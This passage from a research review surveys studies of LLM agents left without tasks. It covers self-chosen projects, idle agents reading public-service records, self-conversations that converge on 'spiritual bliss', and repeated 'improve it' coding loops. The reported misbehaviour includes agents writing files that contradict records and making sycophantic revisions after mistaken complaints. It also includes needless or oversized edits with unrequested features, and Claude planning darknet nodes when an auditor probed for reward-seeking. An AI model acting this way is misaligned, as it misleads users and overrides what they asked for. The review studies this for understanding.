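Qwen3-4B, the small model that Nachkov and colleagues asked to choose its own tasks, also tended to choose beginner projects. Besides the calculators and password generators, it wrote prime-number checkers, a palindrome checker and a converter between Celsius and Fahrenheit. It solved these tasks very well but was weak at choosing them. The researchers note that a model like this has probably never been trained to think up tasks.

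The agent repeated tasks because its notes sometimes gave a result without the task it belonged to. When the researchers encouraged it to write down the task, action and outcome together, its choices were more varied than in any other setup they tried.

Some of these problems are probably limits of a small model. The agent could answer questions about a program in its folder, but it did not recognize the program as its own source code. Given a vague request, it sometimes gave up early or did not look around enough. Larger models do better on both problems. Szeider's agents wrote at length about their own architecture, and Claude Opus 4.5 discovered nearly everything in the simulated worlds of Ye and colleagues.

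Other findings also apply to larger models. Codex's to-do app is as conventional as a calculator, so the tendency to choose textbook projects does not disappear with size. Any agent that restarts with an incomplete record can repeat itself, however capable it is. Nachkov and colleagues describe what they observed but did not count it, so their study cannot show how often any of this happens.

### Reading and doing nothing

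*Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) reports by far the largest experiment of this kind. It used four sets of files modelled on public services: a city's budget round, a hospital's staffing plan, a college's course catalogue and a programme for monitoring waterways. Each set contained unfinished work, such as reviews awaiting a decision or gaps in the records. Ten models received either one of three open-ended prompts, including "Do what you want.", or a plain request to summarise the files. An agent could list, read and write files, run Python and declare itself finished, all within 50 turns. The temperature was 0.7, so repeated runs could differ much more than Szeider's.

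In 1,800 runs with open-ended prompts, the agents nearly always read the records (96.9%) but rarely did anything with them. In 80.3% of runs, the agent wrote no file and carried on until it reached a limit. In another 2.7%, it read the records, wrote nothing and stopped. It wrote only filler, such as a file saying "hello world", in 6.3% of runs. It produced something consistent with the records in 9.3%, and something that contradicted them in 1.4%.

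Part of this inactivity comes from how the experiment worked. The agents had no way to ask a person anything, and in 32.4% of the open-ended runs the agent stated that it needed an instruction. Many of those agents might have gone on to do something if they had had someone to talk to. The outcomes were also based on written files, so an agent that philosophised for 50 turns without saving anything would count as idle. Reflection of that sort made up 6.2% of all turns. Szeider's agents had little to do except write, so they could hardly have looked idle in the same way.

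The prompt "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." led to much the same behaviour as the open-ended prompts in the nine models that Kozachek and Srivastava could compare. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which replaced Claude Sonnet 4 in these runs, behaved very differently. It worked on at least one of the pending problems in 87% of its runs, but in 35% it wrote a file that contradicted the records. When the prompt asked for a summary, agents overall produced something in 86.0% of runs, but in half of the runs they never read the records they were supposed to summarise.

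### Does the repetition count against curiosity?

The fourth prediction in the previous section was that curious agents should leave what they have mastered. Kozachek and Srivastava's agents instead spent 27.3% of all turns rereading files they had already read. One Mistral model opened the introductory file on its first turn and was reading it again on its fiftieth. Only the agent could change the files, so rereading them could not reveal anything new.

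This is the best evidence so far against a drive for novelty, with two reservations. Kozachek and Srivastava do not say how much of each run stayed in the model's context, and an agent that can no longer see a file has a good reason to open it again. Each set of records also held only nine to eleven files beyond the introductory ones, so an agent that read thoroughly would run out of new material long before turn 50. It could still have made something new by writing or running code, as curious agents in mazes did by firing their weapons, but it rarely did either. It ran code in 3.0% of turns and created files in 3.7%. These results also count against the second prediction, that agents multiply variations they can produce at will.

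Looping may also be a weakness that more capable models don't have. Claude Sonnet 4 typically read each file once, wrote one summary and stopped. In one run it finished on turn 9.

The other experiments are weaker evidence about boredom than they seem. Qwen3-4B repeated tasks that were missing from its notes, an exception the prediction allows for. Ou's restarts wiped the machine, so each new agent had no record of having built the Game of Life before. Within a run, Claude stayed with one subject but kept adding new things to it, which could come from either curiosity or habit.

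### The same choices in different surroundings

The fifth prediction is that default tendencies lead a model to make similar choices in new surroundings and lead different models to make different choices. Kozachek and Srivastava also come close to testing this, because their data include 1,000 runs of the same ten models in a sandbox without public-service records. The table gives the share of open-ended runs in which an agent produced a file or set itself a task.

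| Model | Nearly empty sandbox | With public-service records |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 98.7% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.3% | 33.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.7% | 32.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% | 18.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | not comparable | 0.0% |
| Each of the other five | 0.0–1.3% | 0.6–4.4% |

Adding the records raised the overall rate only slightly, from 16.0% to 18.7%, and the models kept roughly the same order (rank correlation 0.79). The rate varied only from 17.6% to 20.4% across the four public services, but from 0% to 90% across models. The four small open models in the table are similar in size yet include both extremes, so ability doesn't explain the spread. A high rate isn't a sign of quality either, since most of the files Apertus wrote were filler.

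The surroundings still mattered for some models. Claude Sonnet 4 produced something three times as often when it had records to work on as it did in the empty sandbox. The models' rankings by how often they read the available files were also nearly unrelated between the two settings (correlation 0.19), but this comparison is weak because the empty sandbox had only two files besides the introductory ones.

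The prompt's wording also affected how often a model did something and, to a lesser extent, what it did. Kozachek and Srivastava reworded the prompts for two of the models. Llama produced something in 30% to 100% of runs, depending on the wording and the setting, but the files it wrote were always filler. With the college's records, Qwen's output stated a need for instructions in 60% of runs with the original prompt, 0% with one rewording and 100% with another. A single prompt is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent will behave in a certain way, and Szeider and Ou each used only one.

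These figures measure how much an agent produces. Whether a model keeps returning to the same subject is a stronger test of its default tendencies, and there are signs that Claude does. The Game of Life appears in Szeider's Opus run, in Ou's restarts and in *Emergent* (2026), a website that Claude made in March 2026 after someone gave it an empty folder and complete creative freedom. Claude explains on the site that it chose to show how complex behaviour arises from simple rules, and the Game of Life is its first example. The three set-ups had little in common apart from the family of models. However, people tend to publish the striking cases, and nobody has counted how often Claude makes something else when given an empty folder.

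Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, studied such leanings more systematically by having 20 models choose between tasks and then carry them out. The models tended to choose tasks whose ideal answers resembled what they wrote when free to write anything. They also picked shorter tasks when the work was tedious, such as alphabetizing words, than when it was creative. More capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences. If that holds for agents with no task, default tendencies will become easier to see as models improve. Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives don't explain many of these preferences, but the preferences could still be a by-product of training that no developer intended.

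The evidence on the newest models is thin. Kozachek and Srivastava's ten models were mostly small or dated from 2024 and 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated Szeider's or Ou's experiment on the leading models of 2026. A short blog post, *What do LLMs do when they are left alone?*, describes two single chats. Asked to do whatever it wanted, Claude Opus 4.6 made a piece of interactive art and GPT-5.4 Pro wrote a poem. The poem is very different from the schedules and version numbers that GPT-5 produced in all three of its runs. A single chat can't show whether OpenAI's models have changed or whether models are just more likely to write poems in a chat window, but the difference is a reason not to assume that one version's habits will carry over to the next.

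## Why do copies of a model left to talk end up in the same place?

In a *self-conversation*, two copies of the same model write to each other with no human and usually no task. Each copy's message is the other's next input, so the only new material is what the copies write. Many of these conversations settle into an *attractor state*, a topic or style that a model's long conversations reach from many starting points.

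The term comes from mathematics. If you type any number into a calculator set to radians and keep pressing the cosine key, the display always settles at about 0.739. Conversations converge much less exactly, and someone has to judge whether two endings are alike, but the pattern is strong in several models. Repetition seems to push a conversation towards some extreme, and training largely determines which one.

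### From a greeting to silence

The best-known case is in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the report Anthropic published with the model in May 2025. Anthropic connected two copies of the model and gave them minimal prompts such as "You have complete freedom".

In a conversation that Anthropic presents as representative, the copies greet each other and suggest comparing their experiences as AI models. By the middle, they congratulate each other on moving "from uncertainty to cosmic participation", and one mentions tears in its "metaphorical eyes". Later they exchange thanks, folded-hands emoji and the word "Namaste". Finally, one copy sends only the word "Silence" in brackets, and the other answers "Perfect stillness".

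In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies quickly turned to consciousness or their own existence. By turn 30, most had moved on to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank messages. Anthropic named this end point the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) gives a figure of over 90% for the whole progression, but in the system card that figure covers only the talk of consciousness.

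Anthropic also counted words in 200 conversations of 30 turns each. "Consciousness" appeared in every conversation, 96 times on average, and "eternal" appeared 54 times on average. Fewer than 17% contained any spiral emoji, but one contained 2,725.

Claude also reached this state within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions in automated tests that gave it specific tasks or roles, some of them harmful. In one of these interactions, where an auditor was trying to draw out dangerous reward-seeking, Claude began by planning a network of darknet nodes and cryptocurrency transfers and ended with short lines about a gateless gate and a pathless path.

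### Other models, other endings

In tests from February 2026, several models each talked with copies of themselves for 30 turns, with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and one of five open invitations, such as "Let's have an open conversation. Explore freely." Each model ended up in roughly the same place whichever invitation was used.

Copies of GPT-5.2 designed procedures. In one conversation they wrote successive versions of a "Growth Contract", a template for planning a career project. Each copy asked the other for details about its job, though neither had one, until one copy picked engineering and continued. Another model spent 30–50% of its turns saying goodbye, in messages that shrank from paragraphs to single punctuation marks.

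Giving the copies a specific topic did not prevent this. When copies of GPT-5.2 were prompted to talk about climbing, they asked about each other's level and goals, discussed why gyms grade routes differently, and drafted a reply for settling an argument about it. They shortened the reply until it read "Grades are local" and "Different gym, different scale", then sent those lines back and forth.

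A system prompt with nine rules against GPT-5.2's habits, including frameworks, version numbers and decision trees, only delayed those habits. The copies began by discussing why busy people feel dissatisfied. By turn 22 they had built a branching decision system, and they finished with a set of rules for drafting a paragraph. With the same rules and climbing as the topic, the copies stayed on climbing in three runs, but by the end they were analysing falls as chains of cause and effect.

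### Measuring where conversations end

Ko and Geiping tried to measure these end points instead of just reading transcripts. They had two copies of each of seven models debate 20 controversial topics, such as phones in schools and medical marijuana, for 20 turns, with one copy arguing for and the other against. Software turned each message into a list of 384 numbers, so that messages with similar meanings got similar numbers. They then subtracted each topic's average to remove differences in subject matter.

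Messages from all the models started in the same region, then each model's messages moved towards a separate area. Some debates were repeated with three random seeds and ended in similar areas. The models also separated when both copies had the neutral role of discussant, so the debate roles alone did not cause the pattern.

Ko and Geiping's main test of whether these areas are distinct is weaker than it looks. For a model $A$ and its nearest neighbour $B$, they divide the average squared distance between the two sets of end points by $A$'s own spread, and they treat a score above 1 as separation. If $\mu$ is the centre of a set and $W$ is its spread around that centre, the score works out as

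$$S(A) = 1 + \frac{W(B) + \|\mu_A - \mu_B\|^2}{W(A)}$$

This score can never be less than 1, and two models with identical sets of end points would score 2. The comparison adds Claude Opus 4.5, in shorter conversations, for a total of eight models, and four of them scored below 2. The models may still differ reliably, but this score does not show that they do.

Differences in what the models wrote are better evidence. A judge model scored each message from 0 to 1 for how much it commented on the conversation itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.331 and Qwen 3.5 averaged 0.116. Grok 4.1 rebutted its partner most often, while GPT-4o mini gradually began to repeat expressions of appreciation and added less and less new content.

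When two different models debated, each usually moved toward its partner's normal end point. On a scale from 0 (its own end point) to 1 (its partner's), GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.665 and Claude Haiku 0.266. Chance variation between runs probably inflates both numbers, so the gap between them is more informative than either value. The models also moved off the line between the two end points, by 73–89% of its length, so they did not simply meet in the middle.

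Models also pick up habits from their conversation partners. In a debate about banning phones, Claude Haiku kept asking whether the two models had really tested their agreement, and Gemini Flash Lite began to comment on the conversation in the same way. In a debate about school uniforms, Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o mini traded compliments until they had mostly stopped arguing.

### How Claude's end point changed

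Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview compares several Claude models. Anthropic ran 200 self-conversations of 30 turns per model, using different phrasings of "You may act freely in this open-ended context". The table gives the most common topic and a characteristic ending for three of the models.

| Model | Most common topic | Characteristic ending |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Spiritual bliss (32%) |
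| Claude Opus 4.6 | Whether the exchange is a performance (46%) | Single emoji (57%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty (50%) | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish (55%) |

Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5% of those of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Part of this change may come from how the conversations were labelled, since Mythos Preview's uncertainty is mostly about its own experience, and it typically opens by asking the other copy what its experience is like. The change in style is clearer. Opus 4.1 used an average of 1,306 emoji per conversation, compared with 37 for Mythos Preview and 0.2 for Opus 4.5.

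Anthropic reports that the spiritual bliss ending disappeared from the Claude 4.5 generation onwards, but Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) found it in Claude Sonnet 4.5 when they ran 60-message self-conversations with seven models for *Worldviews in Large Language Models*. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached the state within the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not reach it.

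The two groups used different prompts and defined the state differently. Anthropic looked for long runs of capitalised affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji. Lopez-Sola and colleagues had a model sort each conversation into six phases, and counted both meditative language and a collapse into symbols as spiritual bliss. A quiet exchange of single emoji could meet the second definition but not Anthropic's.

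It is less clear where newer Claude models end up. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 lists no section on self-conversations, and neither do the cards for Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

### A small bias, repeated

Ko and Geiping cite an explanation from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which each copy reflects back a slightly stronger version of its partner's positive tendencies. These small steps compound quickly. Suppose a message has a 5% chance of being mostly about gratitude, which is odds of 1 to 19. If each reply raises the odds for the next one by 20%, then after 30 replies the odds are 237 times higher, and the chance is 93%.

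Repetition seems to reinforce itself, even without a prompt that invites it. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), two models were given only a starting sentence, with no system instructions or shared memory. Many of their conversations became repetitive after some steps, and both models then kept producing similar text. The experiment limited each message to 50 tokens, which often cut sentences short and may have affected how the models repeated themselves.

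A model can also escalate without a second copy. In an Anthropic test where the user sent nothing but "hi", Claude Mythos Preview was confused for about seven turns. It then chose a way to entertain itself, such as a serialised story, and made it more elaborate over 50 to 100 turns. Eventually its replies shrank to one or two emoji or a "hi". The user contributed almost nothing, so the model must have been building mainly on its own earlier messages.

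Amplification does not explain why models go in different directions. Ko and Geiping's judge gave six models similar scores for flattery in the first turns, from 0.34 to 0.40. By the last turns, the scores had risen to about 0.54 for Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5, but fallen to 0.17 for Claude Haiku and 0.15 for Grok. In conversations between neutral discussants, each model's stated position on the topic also settled at its own level instead of becoming ever more extreme.

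### A return to pretraining

A long conversation between two assistants is unlike most of what a model sees in post-training. Perhaps the effects of post-training wear off, and the model goes back to continuing text as it did after pretraining, when it was prone to repeating patterns.

OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, allows a test of this idea because its developer publishes snapshots, called checkpoints, from each stage of training. The February tests included self-conversations at several of these:

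- In supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example answers, an early checkpoint repeated safety policies followed by growing chains of postscripts. By step 6,000, every conversation had locked into two messages repeated word for word.
- After direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, the conversations were much more varied. They included programming tutorials and a fantasy story that kept moving forward.
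- Early in reinforcement learning, the copies discussed physics and gene editing. By step 2,300, four of five conversations consisted of short meditative phrases such as "Just being. Together."

The finished OLMo models had no single consistent end point. With only about five conversations per checkpoint, the exact proportions mean little, but the kind of loop clearly changed during post-training. If the loops came only from pretraining, they should have looked more alike across stages.

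Some results from Lopez-Sola and colleagues fit a partial return to pretraining better. They gave models a survey, designed for people, about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. A pretrained version of Llama 3.1 70B answered much as people do, while the post-trained version gave bleaker answers on three of the four scales. After self-conversations, the scores of six other models rose on all four scales, towards the human range, as expected from such a return. However, a warm conversation could also raise the scores of a model that had lost none of its post-training, and the open-ended prompt may account for part of the rise.

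### A trained character

A third explanation is that the end point comes from the character that post-training gives the model. Without a user to supply a topic, two copies of a curious, warm assistant would keep encouraging each other's curiosity and warmth, while two copies of a methodical one would keep improving each other's plans.

This account explains the differences between models better than the first two do. GPT-5.2's procedures resemble the schedules and version numbers that GPT-5 produced in Szeider's experiment, where agents worked alone. OLMo's loops changed as its training changed, and Claude's end point changed from one generation to the next.

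Giving one copy a different role also changed the subject but didn't stop the escalation. In one of the February tests, a copy of Grok played a user who was bored at work and wanted help with a spreadsheet. The conversation began normally, but several turns later the copies were writing in all capitals about fantasy football and a video game. When a copy of Claude played the user, the conversation turned into a long series of goodbyes, including a description of the laptop closing. In both cases, repetition seems to have driven the escalation, and the model's usual style shaped the form it took.

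The character explanation is incomplete. Anthropic says the spiritual state emerged without intentional training, so it is at most a by-product of training. Claude's character also can't explain why models from three other developers reached a similar state. Those models may have learned similar characters, since developers all train assistants to be agreeable and many train on text written by other models. But nobody has shown that this is the cause.

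Lopez-Sola and colleagues take the opposite view, that the state reflects the dynamics of dialogue itself rather than any particular model. But three of their seven models mostly failed to reach it under the same conditions, which suggests that dialogue alone is not enough. A stronger test would train copies of one checkpoint into several different characters and see whether researchers could predict each one's end point.

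### A real preference

Perhaps Claude Opus 4 entered the spiritual state because it wanted to be there. When Anthropic showed the model transcripts of its conversations with itself, the model called them positive and said such conversations should continue. The 13% rate in the automated tests also suggests a pull strong enough to draw Claude away from an assigned task.

But when Anthropic let the copies end a conversation at any time, they stopped after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically left before the spiritual language, emoji and silence began. This is evidence that the copies do not strongly prefer that final state, unless they did not foresee where the conversation was heading. They may still prefer to discuss consciousness.

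Anthropic also had Claude Opus 4 choose between pairs of tasks. It preferred tasks that left it free to choose what to do, but showed no consistent preference for any topic. Its praise for the transcripts is weaker evidence than these choices, because Anthropic found that simple changes to the prompt could make the model claim to be a person or dismiss the idea that it had any welfare.

### Noticing the loop

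Some models notice that they are repeating themselves and try to do something else. In a debate about New Year's resolutions, Claude Haiku 4.5 told the other copy that it needed to "gently interrupt this pattern", which Ko and Geiping describe as a deliberate interruption of the loop. This shows that a model can resist the pull, and that it can use the record of a conversation to recognise what has gone wrong.

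But models that comment on the loop can get stuck repeating those comments. In Ko and Geiping's data, comments on the conversation itself made up 6.5% of Claude Haiku's argumentative moves in the first turns and 47.6% in the last. The same problem occurs in Claude Mythos Preview's most common ending. In one conversation, a copy promised to let the next symbol be the last word, but the goodbyes continued.

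In another of the February tests, Claude Sonnet talked with Grok. The two invented a colour called "synchroil", wrote a covenant to honour it and performed a ritual. Claude then warned that the conversation showed signs of "pattern-lock" and proposed ending it. Grok agreed, but they went on to exchange nearly identical lines of symbols. By contrast, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 that had been swapping blank messages broke their silence, at least briefly, when one pointed out that the silence was itself a loop.

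To escape the loop, a model that has identified it evidently still needs another topic or permission to stop.

### Moltbook

Many posts on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that launched in early 2026, are about consciousness, including some of the most upvoted. The forum looks like a large natural version of these experiments, but people steered some of the posts, so it cannot show what agents would write on their own. Votes may also make a topic look more common than it is, and agents that read popular posts have a reason to write about the same things.

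A small simulation avoids some of these problems. Claude agents received Moltbook's main prompts and a sample of the forum's data, then wrote in a thread with no people involved. After turn 20 they were discussing consciousness, and one described the conversation as a small proof of collective consciousness. This suggests that agents could have written some of Moltbook's posts on the subject without people steering them. But consciousness was already a popular topic on the forum, so the sample may have prompted the agents to discuss it.

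### Novelty, boredom and habit

The second prediction from curiosity research was that agents multiply variations they can produce at will. Claude Opus 4's spirals, the endless farewells and Mythos Preview's stories about "hi" all fit this prediction. Ko and Geiping also found that the models' vocabulary shrank over a conversation while the subject drifted further from the starting point, so the models were producing new content from fewer words. But these copies could have raised any subject they knew about, and they mostly stayed with one. Those that repeated the same message word for word were not producing variations.

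Loops are stronger evidence than the rereading in the previous section against the fourth prediction, that a curious agent leaves what it has mastered. The agents that reread files may have lost the record of their earlier reading. That is much less likely here, because a copy that answers "Grades are local" with "Grades are local" has the same line in the message just before its own. Most of these set-ups required a reply at every turn, and Claude Opus 4 stopped early when it could. Some of the repetition therefore comes from being unable to end the conversation, but the copies could still have changed the subject.

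The fifth prediction, based on default tendencies, does best. GPT-5.2 designed procedures after all five open invitations, and Ko and Geiping's models kept recognisable styles across 20 topics. Given the same prompts, different models ended up in different places. The changes between Claude generations show that these tendencies can be specific to one version of a model rather than shared by the whole family. The conversation partner also matters, because an agent as easily influenced as GPT-4.1 nano may show its partner's habits more than its own.

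## What do agents do when told to make something better?

An agent told to improve something has material to work on, unlike copies of a model left to talk to each other. In experiments so far, agents made most of their useful changes early but kept editing, and the work usually got longer. Permission to stop and the choice of model both make a large difference.

### Two hundred passes over one app

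Gricha (2025), in *The highest quality codebase*, describes telling Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 200 times to improve the quality of an app written mostly in TypeScript. The passes took about 36 hours in total.

| | Before | After | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of TypeScript | about 20,000 | about 84,000 | 4.2 times |
| Tests | about 700 | 5,369 | 7.7 times |
| Comment lines | about 1,500 | about 18,700 | 12.5 times |

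(Some accounts say the code grew from 47,000 to 120,000 lines, but those figures count every type of file.)

The agent added an average of 23 tests per pass but neglected the end-to-end tests, which operate the whole app as a user would. These mattered most, because an app can fail even when each of its parts passes its own test. The app still worked at the end, with a few new bugs, but its owner had four times as much code to maintain.

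This was one run on one app, and Gricha adjusted the prompt along the way, so the agent did not receive the same instruction all 200 times. The loop also started a new pass regardless of what the agent had concluded in the last one.

### Why one program got a hundred times faster

Repeated requests can also produce large, real gains. In January 2025, a data scientist asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a short program and then replied "write better code" four times. The program had to generate a million random whole numbers between 1 and 100,000 and find the difference between the largest and smallest whose digits add up to 30. The first version took 657 milliseconds to run.

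| Reply | Speed compared with the first version | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | Works out every possible digit sum once, in advance |
| 2 | 5.1 times, after manual fixes | Splits the work between several processes |
| 3 | 4.1 times | Adds more structure and returns to a slower way of adding digits |
| 4 | about 100 times | Compiles the digit sums into fast machine code |

Claude had real room to reduce the running time because the task stayed fixed and the first version wasted a lot of work. For example, a million numbers drawn from 100,000 possible values contain many repeats, so calculating each value's digit sum only once removes about nine-tenths of those calculations. Claude had evidently learned many such techniques in training. It never saw the timings, but the data scientist could use them to check whether each version was an improvement.

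The fourth reply also added performance monitoring, a clean shutdown procedure and a decorated table of results. Nobody had asked for these, and they suit a large company's servers. The timings don't show whether these features made the program better or worse.

Speed is also an incomplete measure, because a program that gives wrong answers can run faster than a correct one. In a second attempt, the data scientist told Claude from the start to optimise the code fully, and its first version was 59 times faster than the original. Later versions added up the digits as if the numbers were written in base 16, which gives wrong answers. One of these ran 100 times faster than the original, and correcting the mistake reduced that to 95 times.

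### Smaller changes, larger programs

Before the goalless runs, Ou built a software pipeline of four agents. A strategist set goals, an executor wrote the code, a tester checked it and a documenter recorded their work. Over a week of continuous running, the changes shrank from substantial features to adjusting a log's format, renaming a variable or handling a case that would never occur. The strategist never suggested rethinking the overall design.

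Ou blames the structure of the pipeline, which required finished code from every cycle and gave agents no way to propose stopping to think for three weeks. The agents may also have run out of obvious improvements. Ou gives no measurements that would distinguish between these explanations.

Ou then removed the documenter and later the tester. With only a strategist and an executor, the program grew to 60,000–70,000 lines over about 500 iterations. The strategist eventually called it "massive" and ordered a large refactor, which the executor could not handle. Variables went missing and the program stopped working. Later cycles gradually restored its functions, but hidden problems remained and there was still no documentation. The lack of a tester may explain why the damage was so extensive, but Ou had also removed the documenter and did not run a controlled comparison.

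Changes also shrink from round to round under controlled conditions. *From Restructuring to Stabilization* had GPT-5.1 refactor 230 Java files for readability five times in a row. The files came from a teaching collection that follows good practice, so they needed little work. GPT-5.1 left 45% of lines unchanged in the first round, then 76%, 86%, 89% and 92%. The average file still grew from 58 lines of code to 73, and from about three methods (named blocks of code) to about six.

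GPT-5.1 seems to have been moving each file towards its own standard of readable code. It saw each version in a fresh conversation, so memory of its earlier edits cannot explain why it slowed down. When the researchers first replaced all the names with meaningless ones, or deleted the comments, the files still ended up with similar amounts of code and similar numbers of methods. But GPT-5.1 kept making small edits, and when the prompt stressed naming, it sometimes renamed things back and forth.

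Other models expanded their work much more. In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) ran 12-turn sessions in which a model repeatedly received its last answer and a request such as "improve it". Code from Claude Sonnet 4 grew more than 40-fold and code from the open model gpt-oss-20b grew 34-fold, though its meaning changed little. Success on the tests often fell to nearly zero by the fourth turn. This drop is weak evidence about ordinary agents, because after the first turn the models no longer saw the original task and may have lost track of what the code had to do.

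In the same experiment, models became more accurate on difficult mathematics problems over successive turns. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 32.4% to 45.2%, and most new correct answers appeared in the last five turns. Asking for more detail on each step worked much better than asking for a different method. Working through a mathematical solution again can uncover a definite error, while code that already works may have no comparable error to find.

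### Growth under clear instructions

The vague goal may not be what makes the code grow. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, gave agents a specification for a program and then a series of new requirements, so that each agent had to keep extending its own code. They measured *verbosity*, the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly long-winded, and *erosion*, the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. If function $f$ has $n_f$ lines and $c_f$ independent paths through it, then

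$$\text{erosion} = \frac{\sum_{f:\,c_f > 10} c_f\sqrt{n_f}}{\sum_{f} c_f\sqrt{n_f}}$$

Suppose a program has one function with 100 lines and 16 paths, and four functions with 25 lines and 4 paths each. The large function contributes 160 and the small ones 20 each, so the erosion is 160/240, or 67%. An agent raises this figure when it keeps adding special cases to one function instead of dividing the work among several.

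Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose as that of 473 human-written projects, and its verbosity grew 6.6 times as fast per step, though a step in a human project is not quite the same as the new set of requirements that made up an agent's step. Prompts that asked for high-quality code made the first version cleaner, but the code then deteriorated at the same rate. Agents evidently tend to accumulate code even when they know exactly what the program should do, so part of the growth in Gricha's app may have come from this tendency rather than from the request for quality.

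### Asking again when the code is clean

*Your Wish Is My Commit* comes closest to a controlled version of the 200 passes. It used 50 short programs for standard algorithms and 10 highly graded student projects, all with little left to improve. A simulated developer asked Codex or Claude Code to refactor each one ten times, without saying what to change or why. Across five models, this came to 3,000 turns.

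Most of the improvement in quality came in the first turn. After that, the quality scores levelled off while the agents kept adding code and making its parts depend more on one another. In the most extreme case, an agent added, deleted or changed 31 times as many lines as the original program had before it first stopped.

Agents often improve fastest early on, even when they get useful feedback. *SWE-CI* (2026), where agents develop software in response to failing tests, reports the steepest progress in the first one to four turns, probably because agents meet the easier requirements first.

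The agents in the refactoring experiment changed nothing in 454 turns, about 15% of the total. In most of these turns they explicitly refused (one wrote, "I'm not going to refactor this again"), and in 60.6% they asked for a concrete goal. But they often went back to editing when the developer asked again.

More reasoning did not solve the problem. When refactoring a binary search program, GPT-5.5 made substantial edits at all five levels of reasoning effort tested, and at higher levels it more often undid or rebuilt its own work. The agent edited more when a simulated expert gave concrete directions than when the developer gave vague ones, but this is less surprising because the expert had asked for specific changes.

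### Would stopping be disobedient?

These prompts are all requests for change, so an agent that is told to "refactor this further" and leaves the code alone has arguably failed to do what the user asked. On this view, endless editing shows obedience and is weak evidence of whether the agent can recognise finished work. This objection applies especially to *Your Wish Is My Commit*, where the developer was deliberately persistent.

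*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test of this objection. The researchers gave agents 200 reports of real bugs that were already fixed in the code. The right response was to leave the program alone, though agents could still add tests or documentation. The table shows how often two models left the program alone under four prompts.

| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
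|---|---|---|
| The bug report alone | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it, or make no changes if it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

The objection is partly right. Models made more needless edits when explicitly told to edit, and far fewer when allowed to do nothing. But when given only a bug report, with no direct order to change anything, the five models tested still made needless edits in 35–65% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 edited the program in about a fifth of cases even when allowed to do nothing.

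The last two rows also show that an agent can recognise that the work is finished and still change it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticed that the bug was gone about equally often under both prompts (79.5% and 81.0%), but it left the code alone much more often when the prompt presented this as acceptable. Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that training is responsible, because the coding tasks used in it nearly always require a change.

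Permission to stop can also lead agents to do nothing when they should act. When Gloaguen and colleagues left a faulty fix in the code that the agent needed to correct, the last prompt raised the share of cases in which the agent wrongly did nothing from 70.7% to 81.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 77.3% to 93.6% for GPT-5.4 mini. The wording seems to have made the agents less willing to edit in general, without making them better at telling whether an edit was necessary.

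Agents can also make unnecessary edits when users complain about code that works. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), they did so after 56–80% of mistaken complaints. Having the agent record its claims before it read the user's reply reduced the rate to 23–50%. Simply telling agents to stand firm also made them ignore many valid complaints.

Agents also make necessary changes larger than they need to be. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, put one or two small errors into each of 400 short Python functions and asked models to repair them. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60 in one function that needed only a one-line change. Asking the models to keep as much of the original code as possible cut average excess editing by about a third, and the share of successful repairs rose by 2.3 percentage points. The original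 request was to "fix and complete" the function, and "complete" may have invited some of the extra code. It can't explain all the excess editing, because some remained after the models were asked to preserve the original.

### When the agent may declare itself finished

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) started six models with an empty system prompt. Each model could rewrite its prompt, test the new version in trial conversations and then replace the old one, for up to 20 rounds. It also had a tool for ending the work. One instruction told the model to create "a better version of yourself" and let it decide what "better" meant. Another asked it to make itself happier, and a third set no goal. Each model had three runs with each instruction.

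Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared themselves finished in every run, with Opus typically taking only one to three rounds. GPT-4o did so in one run out of nine. Stroganov extended one of GPT-4o's improvement runs to 101 rounds, and the model was still adding material, such as frameworks for calming people in a crisis. The other three models fell in between. Grok-4 stopped when it had no goal or was pursuing happiness, but not when told to improve.

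The instruction therefore matters for some models, but the differences between models were generally larger. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its behaviour may not be typical of newer OpenAI models. Writing a system prompt is also different from maintaining an app. Still, other Claude models stopped readily when their decision to stop was final, which suggests that Claude Code kept working in Gricha's experiment in large part because of the loop.

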